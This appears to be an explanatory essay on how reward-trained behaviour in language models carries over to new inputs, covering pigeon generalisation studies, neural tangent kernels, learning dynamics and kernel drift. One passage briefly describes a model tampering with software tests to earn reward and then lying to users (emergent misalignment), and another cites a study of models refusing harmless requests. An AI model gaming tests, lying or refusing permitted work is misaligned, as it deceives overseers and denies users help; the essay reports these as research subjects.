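# How reward-trained behaviour generalises to new inputs, and whether architecture and pretraining decide it

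## What would make a rewarded behaviour carry over to new inputs?

Reinforcement learning, or reward training, is a way to train a computer system by scoring its outputs. A person or an automatic check gives each output a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This changes the system's policy, the mapping from an input to probabilities over the possible actions. For a program that plays a video game, the input is the picture on the screen and the actions are button presses. For a large language model, the input is the text so far and the action is the choice of the next token, a word or a fragment of one.

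Reward training comes late in a language model's development. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a neural network learns to predict text by training on a huge collection of it. Developers usually follow this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example outputs. Sometimes they also use preference optimisation, often direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without sampling anything new from the model. In reward training, the model learns from its own scored attempts. Researchers call the score a verifiable reward when an automatic check computes it, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running a software test.

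Each training stage uses a finite set of inputs, and users then supply others. A model rewarded for solving mathematics problems will later receive contract clauses and requests for birthday poems. These inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning they are of a kind that the training stage did not contain. The model still responds to each of them, and it is not obvious why a reward for a correct sum should change those responses.

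### What the reward leaves open

The simplest possible policy is a lookup table with one row for each input and a probability for each of four actions in every row. At the start, every action has a probability of 25%. Reward training on 100 inputs pushes the probability of the rewarded action close to 100% in each of their rows. The row for any other input stays at 25% for each action, however long training on the same 100 inputs continues, because no update changes that row.

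Now consider a policy that ignores its input and keeps a single row for everything. If "left" happens to be the rewarded action on all 100 training inputs, this policy also reaches a nearly perfect score, and it will go left on every new input. The two policies were trained on the same inputs and rewards, so the difference in what they transfer must come from how the learner is built.

The number of behaviours that fit the training data grows quickly with the number of unseen inputs. For ten unseen inputs with four possible actions each, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, ways to choose one action per input, all compatible with a perfect score on the original 100 inputs. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to one of the many functions that fit its training data equally well, rather than another. In a neural network, it comes from the architecture, the initial parameters, the training algorithm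 and, for a language model, everything that pretraining has left in the parameters. A network also uses largely the same parameters to compute its outputs for all inputs, so an update made for one input generally changes the outputs for others. The size of this effect for a given pair of inputs is called their implicit similarity.

A well-known formulation of what reward does, from AI alignment research, also relies on similarity. It starts from credit assignment, in which a learning system works out which decisions led to the reward and becomes more likely to repeat them in similar situations. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, and a trained system need not have the reward as its goal. If a model reaches a correct answer by guessing it and working backwards, the reward strengthens that method, even if the developers had another in mind. The formulation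 seems right as far as it goes, but its predictions about new inputs depend on what counts as "similar". No two inputs are similar for the lookup table, while all inputs are similar for the single-row policy. A theory of transfer therefore needs a measurable definition of similarity.

### Pigeons and the law of distance

Psychologists studied this problem long before machine learning researchers did, and they call it stimulus generalisation. Guttman and Kalish published the standard experiment in 1956, and Blough's *Experimental Measurement and Computation of Similarity* describes it. Pigeons received intermittent rewards for pecking a key lit with light of 550 nanometres. The rewards then stopped, and the experimenters presented 11 wavelengths between 490 and 610 nanometres many times in random order. The birds pecked most at the trained wavelength and less at wavelengths further from it,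 with the fewest pecks at 490. The curve of responses against wavelength is called a generalisation gradient.

Blough explains why a single gradient is not enough to measure how similar two lights look to a pigeon. The pigeons responded about equally to 540 and 570 nanometres, yet those two lights probably do not look alike to them. They also responded more to 560 than to 540, although both are 10 nanometres from the trained light. Physical distance is therefore the wrong scale, and one curve does not contain enough information to find the right one. Guttman and Kalish had also trained other birds at other wavelengths, and in 1965 the psychologist Roger Shepard analysed five of the resulting gradients together. He found that squeezing the wavelength axis, mostly between 560 and 580 nanometres, gave all five approximately the same shape. This adjustment can work only if one underlying scale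 of similarity governs all the gradients.

Shepard (1987) used such rescaled data to propose a general law in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*. Under this law, the probability that a learned response carries over to a new stimulus decays exponentially with that stimulus's distance from the original one in a "psychological space", a map on which distances represent dissimilarity. The law is written g(d) = e^(−λd), where d is the distance and λ sets how fast the probability falls.

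Shepard also had an explanation for the exponential shape. An animal that finds one berry edible can infer that some region of the psychological space around that berry contains edible things, but it does not know where the region ends. The chance that a second berry is edible is the chance that a region covering the first also covers the second. On a line the calculation is short:

- Let the region be a stretch of length s. If it covers the first point and is otherwise equally likely to lie anywhere, it also covers a point at distance d with probability 1 − d/s when s is greater than d, and with probability zero otherwise.
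- Longer stretches are more likely to cover the first point to begin with, so each length counts in proportion to s times its prior probability p(s).
- Averaging over all lengths gives g(d) = ∫(s − d)p(s)ds, taken from d to infinity, divided by the mean length μ.
- If p(s) is itself exponential, which is the least committal choice when only the mean is known, the result is exactly e^(−d/μ).

Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, add that other reasonable choices of p(s) also give a curve close to an exponential. The argument links the form of generalisation to a prior belief about how the world divides into kinds, which is an inductive bias.

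The law has held up in honeybees. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports exponential gradients in bees that had learned the position of food relative to a landmark. But in *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, rats that had learned to approach a panel of a certain length approached a panel twice as long even more strongly. Distance from the trained stimulus alone cannot explain this, because it predicts the strongest response to the trained panel.

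### When people follow a rule

A more serious rival explanation comes from studies of human subjects, and the contrast is clearest when the learner has to tell two similar stimuli apart. In 1957, Hanson rewarded pigeons for responding to light at 550 nanometres but not at 560. In the test, the birds responded more to 540 than to the trained 550, but their responses dropped sharply at 530 and below. Theories based on similarity can account for this "peak shift". Reward raises responding around 550 and its absence lowers responding around 560, so the sum of the two overlapping curves peaks slightly below 550. Both effects fade at wavelengths further away.

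People given comparable tasks usually do best on the most extreme stimuli, even though these resemble the training examples least, as one would expect if they were applying a rule such as "the bluer one goes left". In *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*, Livesey and McLaren (2009) observed people shifting to this pattern during a test. Thirty-two participants learned to sort two very similar greens, and were right on only about two thirds of trials by the end of training. They then sorted 15 hues, from greenish yellow to greenish blue, without feedback. Early in the test, their accuracy peaked near the trained colours and fell off beyond them, as it does in pigeons. Later, it rose all the way to the extremes. A second experiment linked the early peak to participants who could not describe the difference between the two greens.

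Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, found that peak shift can reappear in people who have learned a rule. Their participants learned to sort displays of coloured circles. One group then took a test in which the rule was easy to apply on only half of the trials, and this group showed a peak shift. Another group, which could use its rule throughout, did not. In the first group, the response pattern on each trial depended on whether the rule had been usable on the previous trial. People seem to hold both the rule and the knowledge that produces peak shift, and test conditions help determine which one governs their responses.

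The difference between rules and distances matters for a theory of transfer because they give opposite predictions when the new input is most unlike the old ones. Wu, Meder and Schulz (2024), in *Unifying principles of generalization*, review the long dispute in psychology and find that it has mostly ended in hybrid models with a Bayesian basis. These models extend Shepard's original argument, which *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* notes covered only generalisation from one known stimulus to one new stimulus. The learner considers many candidate rules h, each of which defines a set of stimuli. If a rule covers all the examples seen, its weight is proportional to its prior probability times 1/|h|^n, where |h| is the size of the set and n is the number of examples; otherwise its weight is zero. The probability that a new stimulus belongs with the examples is the total weight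 of the rules that include it.

If two rules are equally probable beforehand and one covers twice as many stimuli as the other, one example that fits both favours the narrower rule two to one, and three such examples favour it eight to one. With few examples, many rules remain plausible, and their sum looks like a smooth gradient of similarity. With more examples, the sum sharpens and the behaviour begins to look like the application of a single rule. But the outcome depends on which rules the learner could consider and how probable each was beforehand, and the model takes both as given.

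### Similar in what respect?

These accounts are flexible, which exposes them to an objection that the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised in 1972. Calling two things similar is uninformative unless one names the respects in which they are similar. An arithmetic question in French shares its subject with an arithmetic question in English and its language with a French poem, and any two inputs have some property in common. Wu and colleagues count this among the famous criticisms of similarity-based theories. It could leave similarity unable to explain how reward training generalises. If the theory counts English and French arithmetic as similar for the network whenever a model rewarded for one improves at the other, and as dissimilar whenever it does not, then no result could count against the theory.

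We can avoid circularity by measuring similarity independently of the transfer it is supposed to explain. Shepard's five gradients do this only partly, since a single scale had to fit all of them. A 1972 study by Riggs and colleagues, described by Blough, went further. They showed pigeons stripes that alternated rapidly between two wavelengths and recorded the retina's electrical response for all pairings of 12 wavelengths. From these responses alone, without any rewarded behaviour, they could draw a map of colour similarity that formed a partial colour circle. Such a map is useful because its predictions about where pecking will spread can turn out to be wrong. Lee and Livesey included a similar check by asking participants how typical each test display was of the ones they had learned. If people sort the extreme displays confidently while rating them as atypical, they are not simply mistaking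 them for familiar ones.

Such a map can't represent similarity that differs by direction, as people's similarity judgements often do, because the distance between two points is the same both ways. Blough's *Theoretical Approaches to Similarity* gives an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Transfer between two tasks may also be stronger in one direction than the other.

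Similarity is easier to measure in neural networks than in pigeons, because researchers can inspect every internal quantity. They can compare the network's feature representations, which are the vectors of internal activations it computes for two inputs. They can also compare the gradients of its output with respect to its parameters at the two inputs, whose inner product is called the empirical neural tangent kernel. Another method is to train a network on data in which two properties always occur together, then test it on inputs where they are separated to see which property it followed. These methods let researchers study Goodman's question about respects empirically.

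### How much the explanation claims

People who explain transfer by similarity may be making any of three claims, which differ in strength, and evidence for a weaker claim is easily mistaken for evidence for a stronger one.

The **weak claim** is that transfer depends on the learner's bias. The lookup table comes close to proving it, because on inputs where the reward gives no information, behaviour must depend on something about the learner. It is hard to see what could refute the claim, and by itself it predicts little more than that different learners may generalise differently from the same rewards.

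The **middle claim** is that a measurable similarity between inputs predicts transfer. For this to hold, it must be possible to measure the similarity without looking at the transfer, and the measurement must correctly predict which inputs a rewarded behaviour will reach and roughly how strongly. Strong transfer between inputs that are far apart on the chosen measure would count against the claim, as the human results with extreme colours count against a theory based on physical resemblance.

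The **strong claim** is that architecture and pretraining fix this similarity before reward training starts. Reward would then select which behaviours to strengthen, but the new inputs they carry over to would already be determined. The strong claim could be false even if a measure predicts transfer very well, because reward training might keep changing the similarity.

Shepard and Kannappan in effect built a small model of the strong claim. They argued that evolution has shaped animals' psychological space more than individual learning has, and they simulated this with a network of 20 input units, one for each stimulus on a line (the pitches of tones, for example). These units fed hidden units that responded to wider and wider ranges of neighbouring stimuli, through connections whose strengths were set in advance. When they reinforced a response to one stimulus, the response to the other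 19 fell off exponentially with distance. Further training made the curve higher but didn't change its form, which the preset connections had determined before the first reward.

They then let the connections into the hidden units change too. After the network had learned ten different responses to the same five stimuli, one after another, a new response spread less readily between those five stimuli and others. Reinforcement had changed how similar the network treated the stimuli as being, though much more slowly than it taught the responses. This was a hand-built network with 20 inputs, so the result doesn't establish how fast this happens in a language model, or whether the change is large enough to matter. But it shows that fixed and shifting similarity can exist in one system, so the strong claim is a matter of degree and training time.

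All of this concerns the same behaviour on new inputs, as when the pigeon pecks at another colour or a model rewarded for solving algebra problems also solves more geometry problems. Reward training can also change other behaviours. A model that earns its reward by tampering with software tests might tamper with tests in another programming language, which is the same behaviour on a new input, but it might also start to lie to users in ordinary conversation. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to broadly harmful behaviour like this.

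The animal experiments provide little evidence about this second kind of spread, because the experimenters measured one response and varied only the stimulus. Predicting it would require knowing how close two behaviours are inside the network, as well as how close the inputs are. Falsifying a test and lying in conversation, for example, have no surface similarity that would suggest they are close inside the network.

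## How does a reward on one input change behaviour on another?

A formula from calculus approximates how one small training step on one input changes a model's outputs on every other input. It covers both how the rewarded behaviour spreads to new inputs and how the training affects other behaviours.

### One training step

Let π(y|x) be the probability that a model gives output y on input x, and let θ stand for all the model's parameters. The model samples an output y and receives a reward r. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm for reward training, then makes the update

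θ_new = θ + η · r · ∇log π(y|x).

The gradient ∇log π(y|x) has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the log-probability of output y on input x changes as that parameter increases. The step size η is a small positive number. When the reward is positive, the update moves the parameters in a direction that makes y more likely on x.

Now take another input x′ and any output y′ that the model could give there. For a small step, the change in log π(y′|x′) is approximately its own gradient multiplied by the change in the parameters:

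Δlog π(y′|x′) ≈ η · r · ⟨∇log π(y′|x′), ∇log π(y|x)⟩.

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, rewarding y on x also makes y′ more likely on x′. If it is negative, y′ becomes less likely, and if it is zero, the probability of y′ doesn't change to this order of approximation.

The reward in this formula is the same number for every x′. It sets the overall size and sign of the effect, while the gradients determine how the effect varies across inputs. The lookup table and the single-row policy from the previous section are the two extremes. Two rows of a lookup table share no parameters, so the inner product of their gradients is zero. The single-row policy has the same gradient for an action whatever the input, so every input receives the full effect.

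Varga, Kulcsár and Haghir Chehreghani (2021), in *Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning*, derived a version of this result for REINFORCE and also used it in reverse. They chose the action probabilities they wanted at certain states of a simulated control task, then solved for the artificial rewards that would produce them. With well-chosen constraints, their wide, shallow networks learned to balance a pole and land a simulated spacecraft within a few episodes, so the formula was accurate enough to control what a small network learned.

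The inner-product approximation is less exact for large models. It ignores terms that grow with the square of the step size, though these are small at the learning rates common in reward training. It also assumes plain gradient steps, but developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's update and so change the weight of each entry in the inner product.

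### A worked example

Suppose a model either writes out its working or answers at once. It represents each input x by two features f(x), and it writes out its working with probability σ(w·f(x)). The two weights in w are trainable, and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns any number s, called a logit, into a probability. Both weights start at zero, so the probability is 0.50 on every input.

The model receives a sum in English, with features (1, 0). It happens to write out its working and earns a reward of 1. The gradient of the log probability is (1 − 0.5) · f(x) = (0.5, 0), so a step of size 1 changes the weights to (0.5, 0). The logit on the trained input is now 0.5, so the probability of writing out its working rises from 0.5 to 0.62. On any other input, the logit is 0.5 times the inner product of that input's features with (1, 0).

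The table shows the result for three more inputs. It also shows a second model that gets the same reward for the same output but has different features.

| Input | Features, model 1 | Probability after the step | Features, model 2 | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum in English (trained) | (1, 0) | 0.62 | (1, 0) | 0.62 |
| Sum in French | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.60 | (0, 1) | 0.50 |
| Poem in English | (0, 1) | 0.50 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.60 |
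| One-word reply in English | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.43 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.57 |

In model 1, the features depend mostly on the subject of the request, so the habit of writing out the working spreads to French sums. The habit becomes rarer when the request is for a one-word reply, although training never penalised it there. In model 2, the features depend on the language, so the same reward spreads the habit to English poems but not to French sums. Someone who saw only the reward and the trained input could not tell the two models apart.

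With inner products, unlike the distances in Shepard's law, behaviour can change more on a new input than on the trained one. An input with features (2, 0) would move to 0.73, further than the trained input, because its feature vector points the same way and is twice as long. The rats' stronger response to the longer panel follows the same pattern.

### The three factors

A language model produces one logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to one. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, used this structure to split the effect of one training step into three factors:

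Δlog π(·|x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y).

The dot in π(·|x′) means the formula gives the change for all tokens at once. When the model learns to imitate a token, the training signal G is the model's current probabilities on x minus the target, a list with 1 for that token and 0 for the rest. If the model already gives the token a probability of 99%, G is nearly zero and the step changes little anywhere. Reward training uses the same G, with the sampled token as the target, and multiplies it by the reward.

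K(x′, x), the empirical neural tangent kernel, contains the inner products between the gradients of the logits on x′ and those on x, one for each pair of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the kernel has 2.5 billion entries for each pair of inputs, so researchers often reduce it to its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Ren and Sutherland interpret this norm as a model-specific measure of similarity. It measures the strength of a connection but not its sign, so it could not distinguish an input like the French sum from one like the one-word reply.

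A(x′) depends only on the model's current probabilities on x′. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes it as a centring operation that subtracts the probability-weighted average change in the logits from each logit's change. This is necessary because one token can become more likely only if others become less likely.

In the worked example, the formula predicts that the log probability will rise by 0.25 on the English sum and 0.20 on the French one. It actually rises by 0.22 and 0.18. The predictions are a little too high because a step of size 1 is large.

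The factor A also affects how much transfer is visible in the model's behaviour. The French sum's logit rose by 0.4, which moved its probability from 0.50 to 0.60. The same rise would have moved a probability of 0.99 only to 0.993, and one of 0.01 only to 0.015. Someone measuring how often the behaviour occurs would see clear transfer in the first case and almost none in the other two, although the kernel is the same in all three. A test that finds no change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that two inputs are unrelated inside the network.

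Ren and Sutherland illustrated the decomposition with a small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. One update on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of the label "4" on images of a 9. Ren shows that the update had almost no effect on images of a 0. Over many updates, the network began to confuse certain pairs, including 4 with 9 and 5 with 3, although the labels did not indicate which digits look alike. The network was trained from scratch with supervised learning, so the example illustrates the kernel but is not evidence about rewards.

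### What the kernel compares in a language model

A language model's input is all the text so far, so the kernel compares pairs of contexts, each made up of a prompt and a partial output. Rewarding a 500-token answer produces the sum of 500 small updates, one for each token, and each update affects other contexts differently.

Two very different prompts can therefore lead to answers that pass through similar contexts. A geometry solution and a reply about a tax bill may both reach a point where the model has a provisional result and could either check it or stop. Rewarding the model for checking in the geometry solution could make it more likely to check at that point in the tax reply, even if the network represents the prompts themselves very differently.

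The evidence that answers carry influence in this way comes from supervised fine-tuning. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, and every 25 updates they measured the probability of various answers to the training questions. For a given question, the correct answer to a different training question kept becoming more likely, even though it was wrong for that question. They suggest that this explains one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with material from another. Paraphrases of the correct answer became more likely at first and then less likely, while scrambled versions of it became less likely throughout. The models also responded to all texts written by ChatGPT as if they were very similar, whatever their meaning. Shared style can evidently make a network treat two texts as similar, and it might affect where a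 reward's influence spreads as much as shared subject does.

Sequences make the calculation much harder. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, applies the decomposition only at the first token of the reply. This is reasonable for refusals, which often show in the opening words, but it would miss a habit such as checking a result halfway through an answer.

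### What changes when the training signal is a reward

The experiments above used imitation. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) extends the decomposition to reward training, where the reward weights each token's contribution. A language model turns each context into a feature representation φ, and a final layer, the classifier W, turns φ into logits. The paper splits the kernel into one part for changes to W and another for changes to the layers that compute φ.

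The representation component comes from changes to W. It equals the inner product of the two contexts' feature representations, ⟨φ(x′), φ(x)⟩, and applies equally to every token. The worked example shows this component, because its features were fixed and only the weights on them changed. The gradient component comes from changes to the earlier layers. It depends on whether parameter changes that alter the features in one context also alter them in the other, and on how the classifier uses those features.

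Tomihari proves that the representation component favours the sampled token whatever the context, provided that the inner product of any two feature representations is never negative. The proof has three steps:

- The push on the logits in the trained context is 1 − π for the sampled token and −π for every other token, where π is each token's current probability. The sampled token therefore has the largest entry.
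- The representation component multiplies the whole list by one number, the inner product of the features. If that number is not negative, no other token can overtake the sampled one.
- Centring subtracts the same amount from every entry, which leaves their order unchanged.

If a model earns a reward for writing "therefore" in a proof, this component also raises "therefore" more than any other token in a birthday poem, and the poem affects only the size of the increase. The exception is when the two contexts' features are exactly perpendicular.

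To see whether the assumption is realistic, Tomihari computed cosine similarities (inner products of features scaled to length one) between 500 prompts. The mean was 0.606 for the model Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 for Qwen2.5-3B, and the lowest values were 0.247 and 0.042. None was negative, but the Qwen minimum is close to zero. The measurements cover only the ends of prompts, whereas the proof needs the assumption to hold for partial answers too. An input like the one-word reply in model 1, with features (−0.6, 0.8), would violate the assumption.

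Training only the classifier removes the gradient component, which comes close to isolating the representation component. Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B this way for one epoch (one pass through the data), and the reward hardly improved. It rose substantially when all the layers were trained. This fits the view that the representation component discriminates poorly between contexts, and that useful learning depends on the gradient component.

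Tomihari also suggests that this result explains why reward training makes outputs less diverse. The model tends to sample tokens that already have high probability, so rewarding them should make them even more likely. In the experiments, the distribution over the first token did become steadily more concentrated during reward training, and the sampled answers became more alike.

Rewards must differ between outputs to change the model's behaviour on average. If every output earned the same reward, the pushes would cancel on average, because each token loses probability whenever the model samples another. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2 and a wrong one with probability 0.2, and only correct answers earn a reward of 1. The average push on each logit is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward of 0.8. This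 comes to 0.12 and 0.04 for the correct answers and −0.16 for the wrong one. The more likely correct answer gets three times the push of the other, although both are equally right. This would happen even in a lookup table, so aligned features are not necessary for a loss of diversity on the trained input, but they could explain how that loss spreads to other inputs.

### Penalties

A negative reward reverses the sign of the update. In the two-action example, a reward of −1 for writing out the working would lower its probability to 0.38 on the English sum and 0.40 on the French one, and raise it to 0.57 for one-word replies. With more than two possible outputs, the lost probability moves to other outputs, but the penalty does not determine which ones.

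Suppose three outputs have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the model receives a penalty of −1 for the least likely one. After a step of size 1 on the logits, the probabilities are about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The middle output has lost more probability than the penalised one. A penalty on an unlikely output moves probability towards whatever was already most likely, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. In their experiments with preference optimisation (DPO), the preferred and rejected answers both became less likely, while the log probability of the tokens the model ranked highest rose from −113 to −63.

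The effect should be milder in reward training, because the model mostly samples outputs that are already fairly likely. A penalty on the first of the three outputs would lower its probability to 0.58 and raise both of the others. But Ren reports that penalties can also do harm in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reward-training algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. GRPO penalises every token in a wrong answer, including those of correct intermediate steps. Removing the most harmful of these penalties improved average results on mathematics benchmarks.

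### In what sense influence is mutual

*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that a gradient step of size η on either of two examples changes the log probability of the other by the same amount, up to terms of order η². The effect is symmetric because the inner product of two gradients is the same in either order. Both steps must start from the same parameters, and in reward training both must use the same reward.

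This symmetry holds for changes in log probability, but not for changes in logits. Suppose the model in the earlier example instead starts with a probability of 0.5 of writing out its working on the English sum and 0.9 on the French sum. To first order, rewarding the habit on either sum raises its log probability on the other by 0.04. But rewarding it on the English sum raises the logit on the French sum by 0.4, while rewarding it on the French sum raises the logit on the English sum by only 0.08, because the model has little left to learn on the French sum. Ren likewise finds that the digits' effects on one another are not strictly symmetric, and attributes this to differences in current probabilities and training signals.

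Transfer between whole tasks can be even more asymmetric, because a task the model often solves supplies more rewarded examples than one it nearly always fails. The theorem also describes only a single update, and *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) argues that analyses of individual updates miss the cumulative change in the policy. Adding up the updates is simple only if the kernel stays roughly constant during training, which is a separate empirical question.

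### Only sampled outputs can earn a reward

The kernel describes how an update on one input affects behaviour on others, but it does not determine which updates take place. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer can supply any answer as the target, whereas in reward training the model must produce an answer before it can be scored. The model's current policy therefore also affects the outcome because it influences which answers are scored.

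The two-action policy shows how strong this constraint is. If writing out the working earns 1 and answering at once earns 0, the model receives a reward only when it writes out the working, which happens with probability p. The update in that case is (1 − p) · f(x), so the average update over many attempts is p(1 − p) · f(x). The multiplier p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, about 0.01 when p is 0.01, and zero when p is zero. The effect on every other input shrinks by the same factor. If the model never shows a skill on one input, rewards on that input cannot spread the skill to another, however similar the two inputs are.

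GRPO has the same limit. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, none differs from the average, so the reward produces no update. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, four sampled answers are all wrong in 96% of cases.

A reward for partial success can teach a model that starts with zero accuracy, as long as some of its failed attempts score higher than others. Zhang and colleagues trained two vision-language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to reassemble images cut into nine shuffled pieces. Both started at 0% accuracy, and a random guess solves only one such puzzle in 362,880. But the reward included credit for each correctly placed piece, and after 27,360 training steps the models solved 66% and 75% of new puzzles.

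The same study shows that the source of the training outputs also affects performance on unrelated inputs. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the original 3-billion-parameter model on worked puzzle solutions from two sources, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the reward-trained copy of the model. Both versions reached 70% on the puzzles. The original model had scored 88.8 on an older task, locating objects in images. That score fell to 74.2 after training on GPT-4o's solutions, but only to 84.6 after training on the reward-trained copy's. Reward training itself left it at 88.4. Both fine-tuned versions learned by imitation, so the choice of outputs must account for much of the difference between them.

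Zhang and colleagues explain this by symmetry. The original model already assigned fairly high probability to the reward-trained copy's solutions, which suggests that pretraining on older material had raised that probability. If so, training on those solutions should in turn improve the model's performance on the older material, or at least do it little harm. This inference assumes that the kernel stayed similar from pretraining onwards, which the experiment does not test directly.

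One of their measurements also shows the limits of kernel size as a predictor. They estimated a lower bound on the kernel's norm between the puzzle solutions and the older task. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimate was generally smaller for GPT-4o's solutions, yet those solutions caused more forgetting. A norm doesn't show whether an update helps or harms the older task, so predicting transfer also requires the sign of the influence.

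## Does a model's similarity stay fixed during training?

Similarity changes during training because the kernel that measures it is computed from gradients, which depend on the parameters, and every update changes the parameters. The strong claim that similarity is fixed before reward training starts is therefore literally false. It can be right only approximately, if similarity changes so little during reward training that a measurement made beforehand still predicts where rewards spread at the end.

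### Why very wide networks keep their kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that the kernel stays constant during training in an idealised network with random initial parameters and infinitely many units in each hidden layer. A rough calculation shows why width keeps the kernel stable. Suppose a layer has N units and the network divides the sum of their contributions by √N, as the proof assumes. With N = 10,000, the gradient of the output with respect to each weight is about 0.01. If every weight moves by 0.01 in the direction that improves the output, the output changes by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. The kernel is an average over the units, and each term changes by only about 1%. With a million units, movements of 0.001 produce the same change in output, and the kernel changes by about 0.1%.

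The scaling matters as much as the width. If the network divided by N instead, each gradient would be 0.0001, and every weight would have to move by about 1 to change the output by the same amount. The initial weights are roughly that size, so the kernel would change however wide the network was.

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, extend the result to a form of reward training in which a network estimates the long-run reward of each action. The training targets change over time because they depend on the network's own earlier estimates, but the kernel of an infinitely wide network still stays constant. The kernel determines how each update spreads to other inputs, but the final estimates also depend on which training batches are used and in what order. *A Theoretical Framework for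 LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) claims similar stability for sufficiently wide transformer decoders, the architecture behind most language models, when they start from pretrained parameters. These results describe a limit of large width and don't show how close a particular model comes to it.

Researchers call training "lazy" when a network stays close to its linearisation,

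f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ⟨∇f₀(x), θ − θ₀⟩,

where the zeros mark the starting values. A model that is linear in its parameters has the same gradients wherever the parameters are, so its kernel cannot change. Great width is one way to make training lazy, but not the only one. The opposite is feature learning, in which the network's representations themselves change.

### One function, learned in two ways

A very small network can show both regimes. Each input is a list of 100 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the first number. The network computes f(x) = Σ g_j v_j x_j, with two trainable parameters, g_j and v_j, for each position j. Every v_j starts at zero, and the g_j all start at one shared value.

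The kernel for two lists is Σ (g_j² + v_j²) x_j x′_j. Two lists that differ only in the first number agree in the other 99 positions, so dividing their kernel by the kernel of a list with itself gives an initial similarity of (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98, whatever the starting value of g.

The network gives the right answer when g₁v₁ = 1 and the other products are zero. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps g₁² − v₁² constant, which determines where the two parameters end up. If the other 99 numbers contain no information about the first, their parameters don't change.

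| Starting value of every g | g₁ and v₁ after training | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 and 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.98 | −0.34 |

Both networks had the same architecture and training data, and they compute the same function after training. The first trained lazily, while the second learned a feature. In the second network, a further update on one of the two lists would now push the output on the other list in the opposite direction. Testing the networks' outputs would not reveal this difference.

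According to earlier theory summarised in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a lazy network learns a task efficiently if its initial kernel already groups inputs as the task requires, but otherwise may need far more data than a network that can change its features. For example, nothing in a randomly initialised image classifier makes it treat photographs of two different dogs as alike, and training makes it useful by changing that. Similarity must therefore change a great deal at some point in a model's development. The strong claim can hold only if most of this change is over by the end of pretraining.

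### The path kernel

In 2020 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos showed that a model trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine, a method that predicts by comparing a new input with its training examples. He did this by adding up, over the whole of training, the effects that the training examples have through the kernel on the output for a new input. He called the accumulated kernel the path kernel because it depends on the path that the parameters take.

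The formula applies to both networks in the table, so it cannot show that similarity stays constant. Nobody can compute the path kernel until training is over, and a different reward would change the path the parameters take and therefore the kernel. The kernel can be used to explain a prediction in hindsight, but the strong claim requires a similarity that exists before the first reward.

### What a high alignment score can hide

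Researchers often measure a kernel's drift by kernel alignment. They compute the kernel for the same set of inputs before and after training, which gives two matrices, K and K′. The alignment is the normalised inner product

A(K, K′) = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖K′‖),

where ⟨K, K′⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the bars denote Frobenius norms. An alignment of 1 means that the matrices are equal up to a positive factor.

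Suppose each of two inputs has a kernel value of 1 with itself before and after training, while their kernel value with each other falls from 0.8 to 0.1. The inner product of the two kernel matrices is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 2.16 and their norms are 1.81 and 1.42, so the alignment is 0.84. The effect of an update for one input on the other has fallen eightfold, but the kernel still looks moderately stable because the unchanged diagonal entries, which describe each input's effect on itself, keep the alignment high.

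In larger matrices, the alignment score can stay high despite bigger changes to one input's kernel values. If 100 inputs have a kernel of 0.8 with one another, and training reduces one input's kernel with the other 99 to zero, the alignment is still 0.99. If that input represented the kind of request a developer was worried about, the developer could not detect the change from the score.

### Pretrained models under supervised training

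Most evidence on drift in language models comes from supervised fine-tuning. In an early analysis, Malladi and colleagues (2022) studied prompt-based fine-tuning, which turns a classification task into filling in a missing word. For example, a film review might end with "It was", and the model must supply "great" or "terrible". They proved that such training can follow a fixed kernel under certain conditions, and found that the wording of the prompt was important. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) write in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* that these results confirm that fine-tuning isn't always close to linear.

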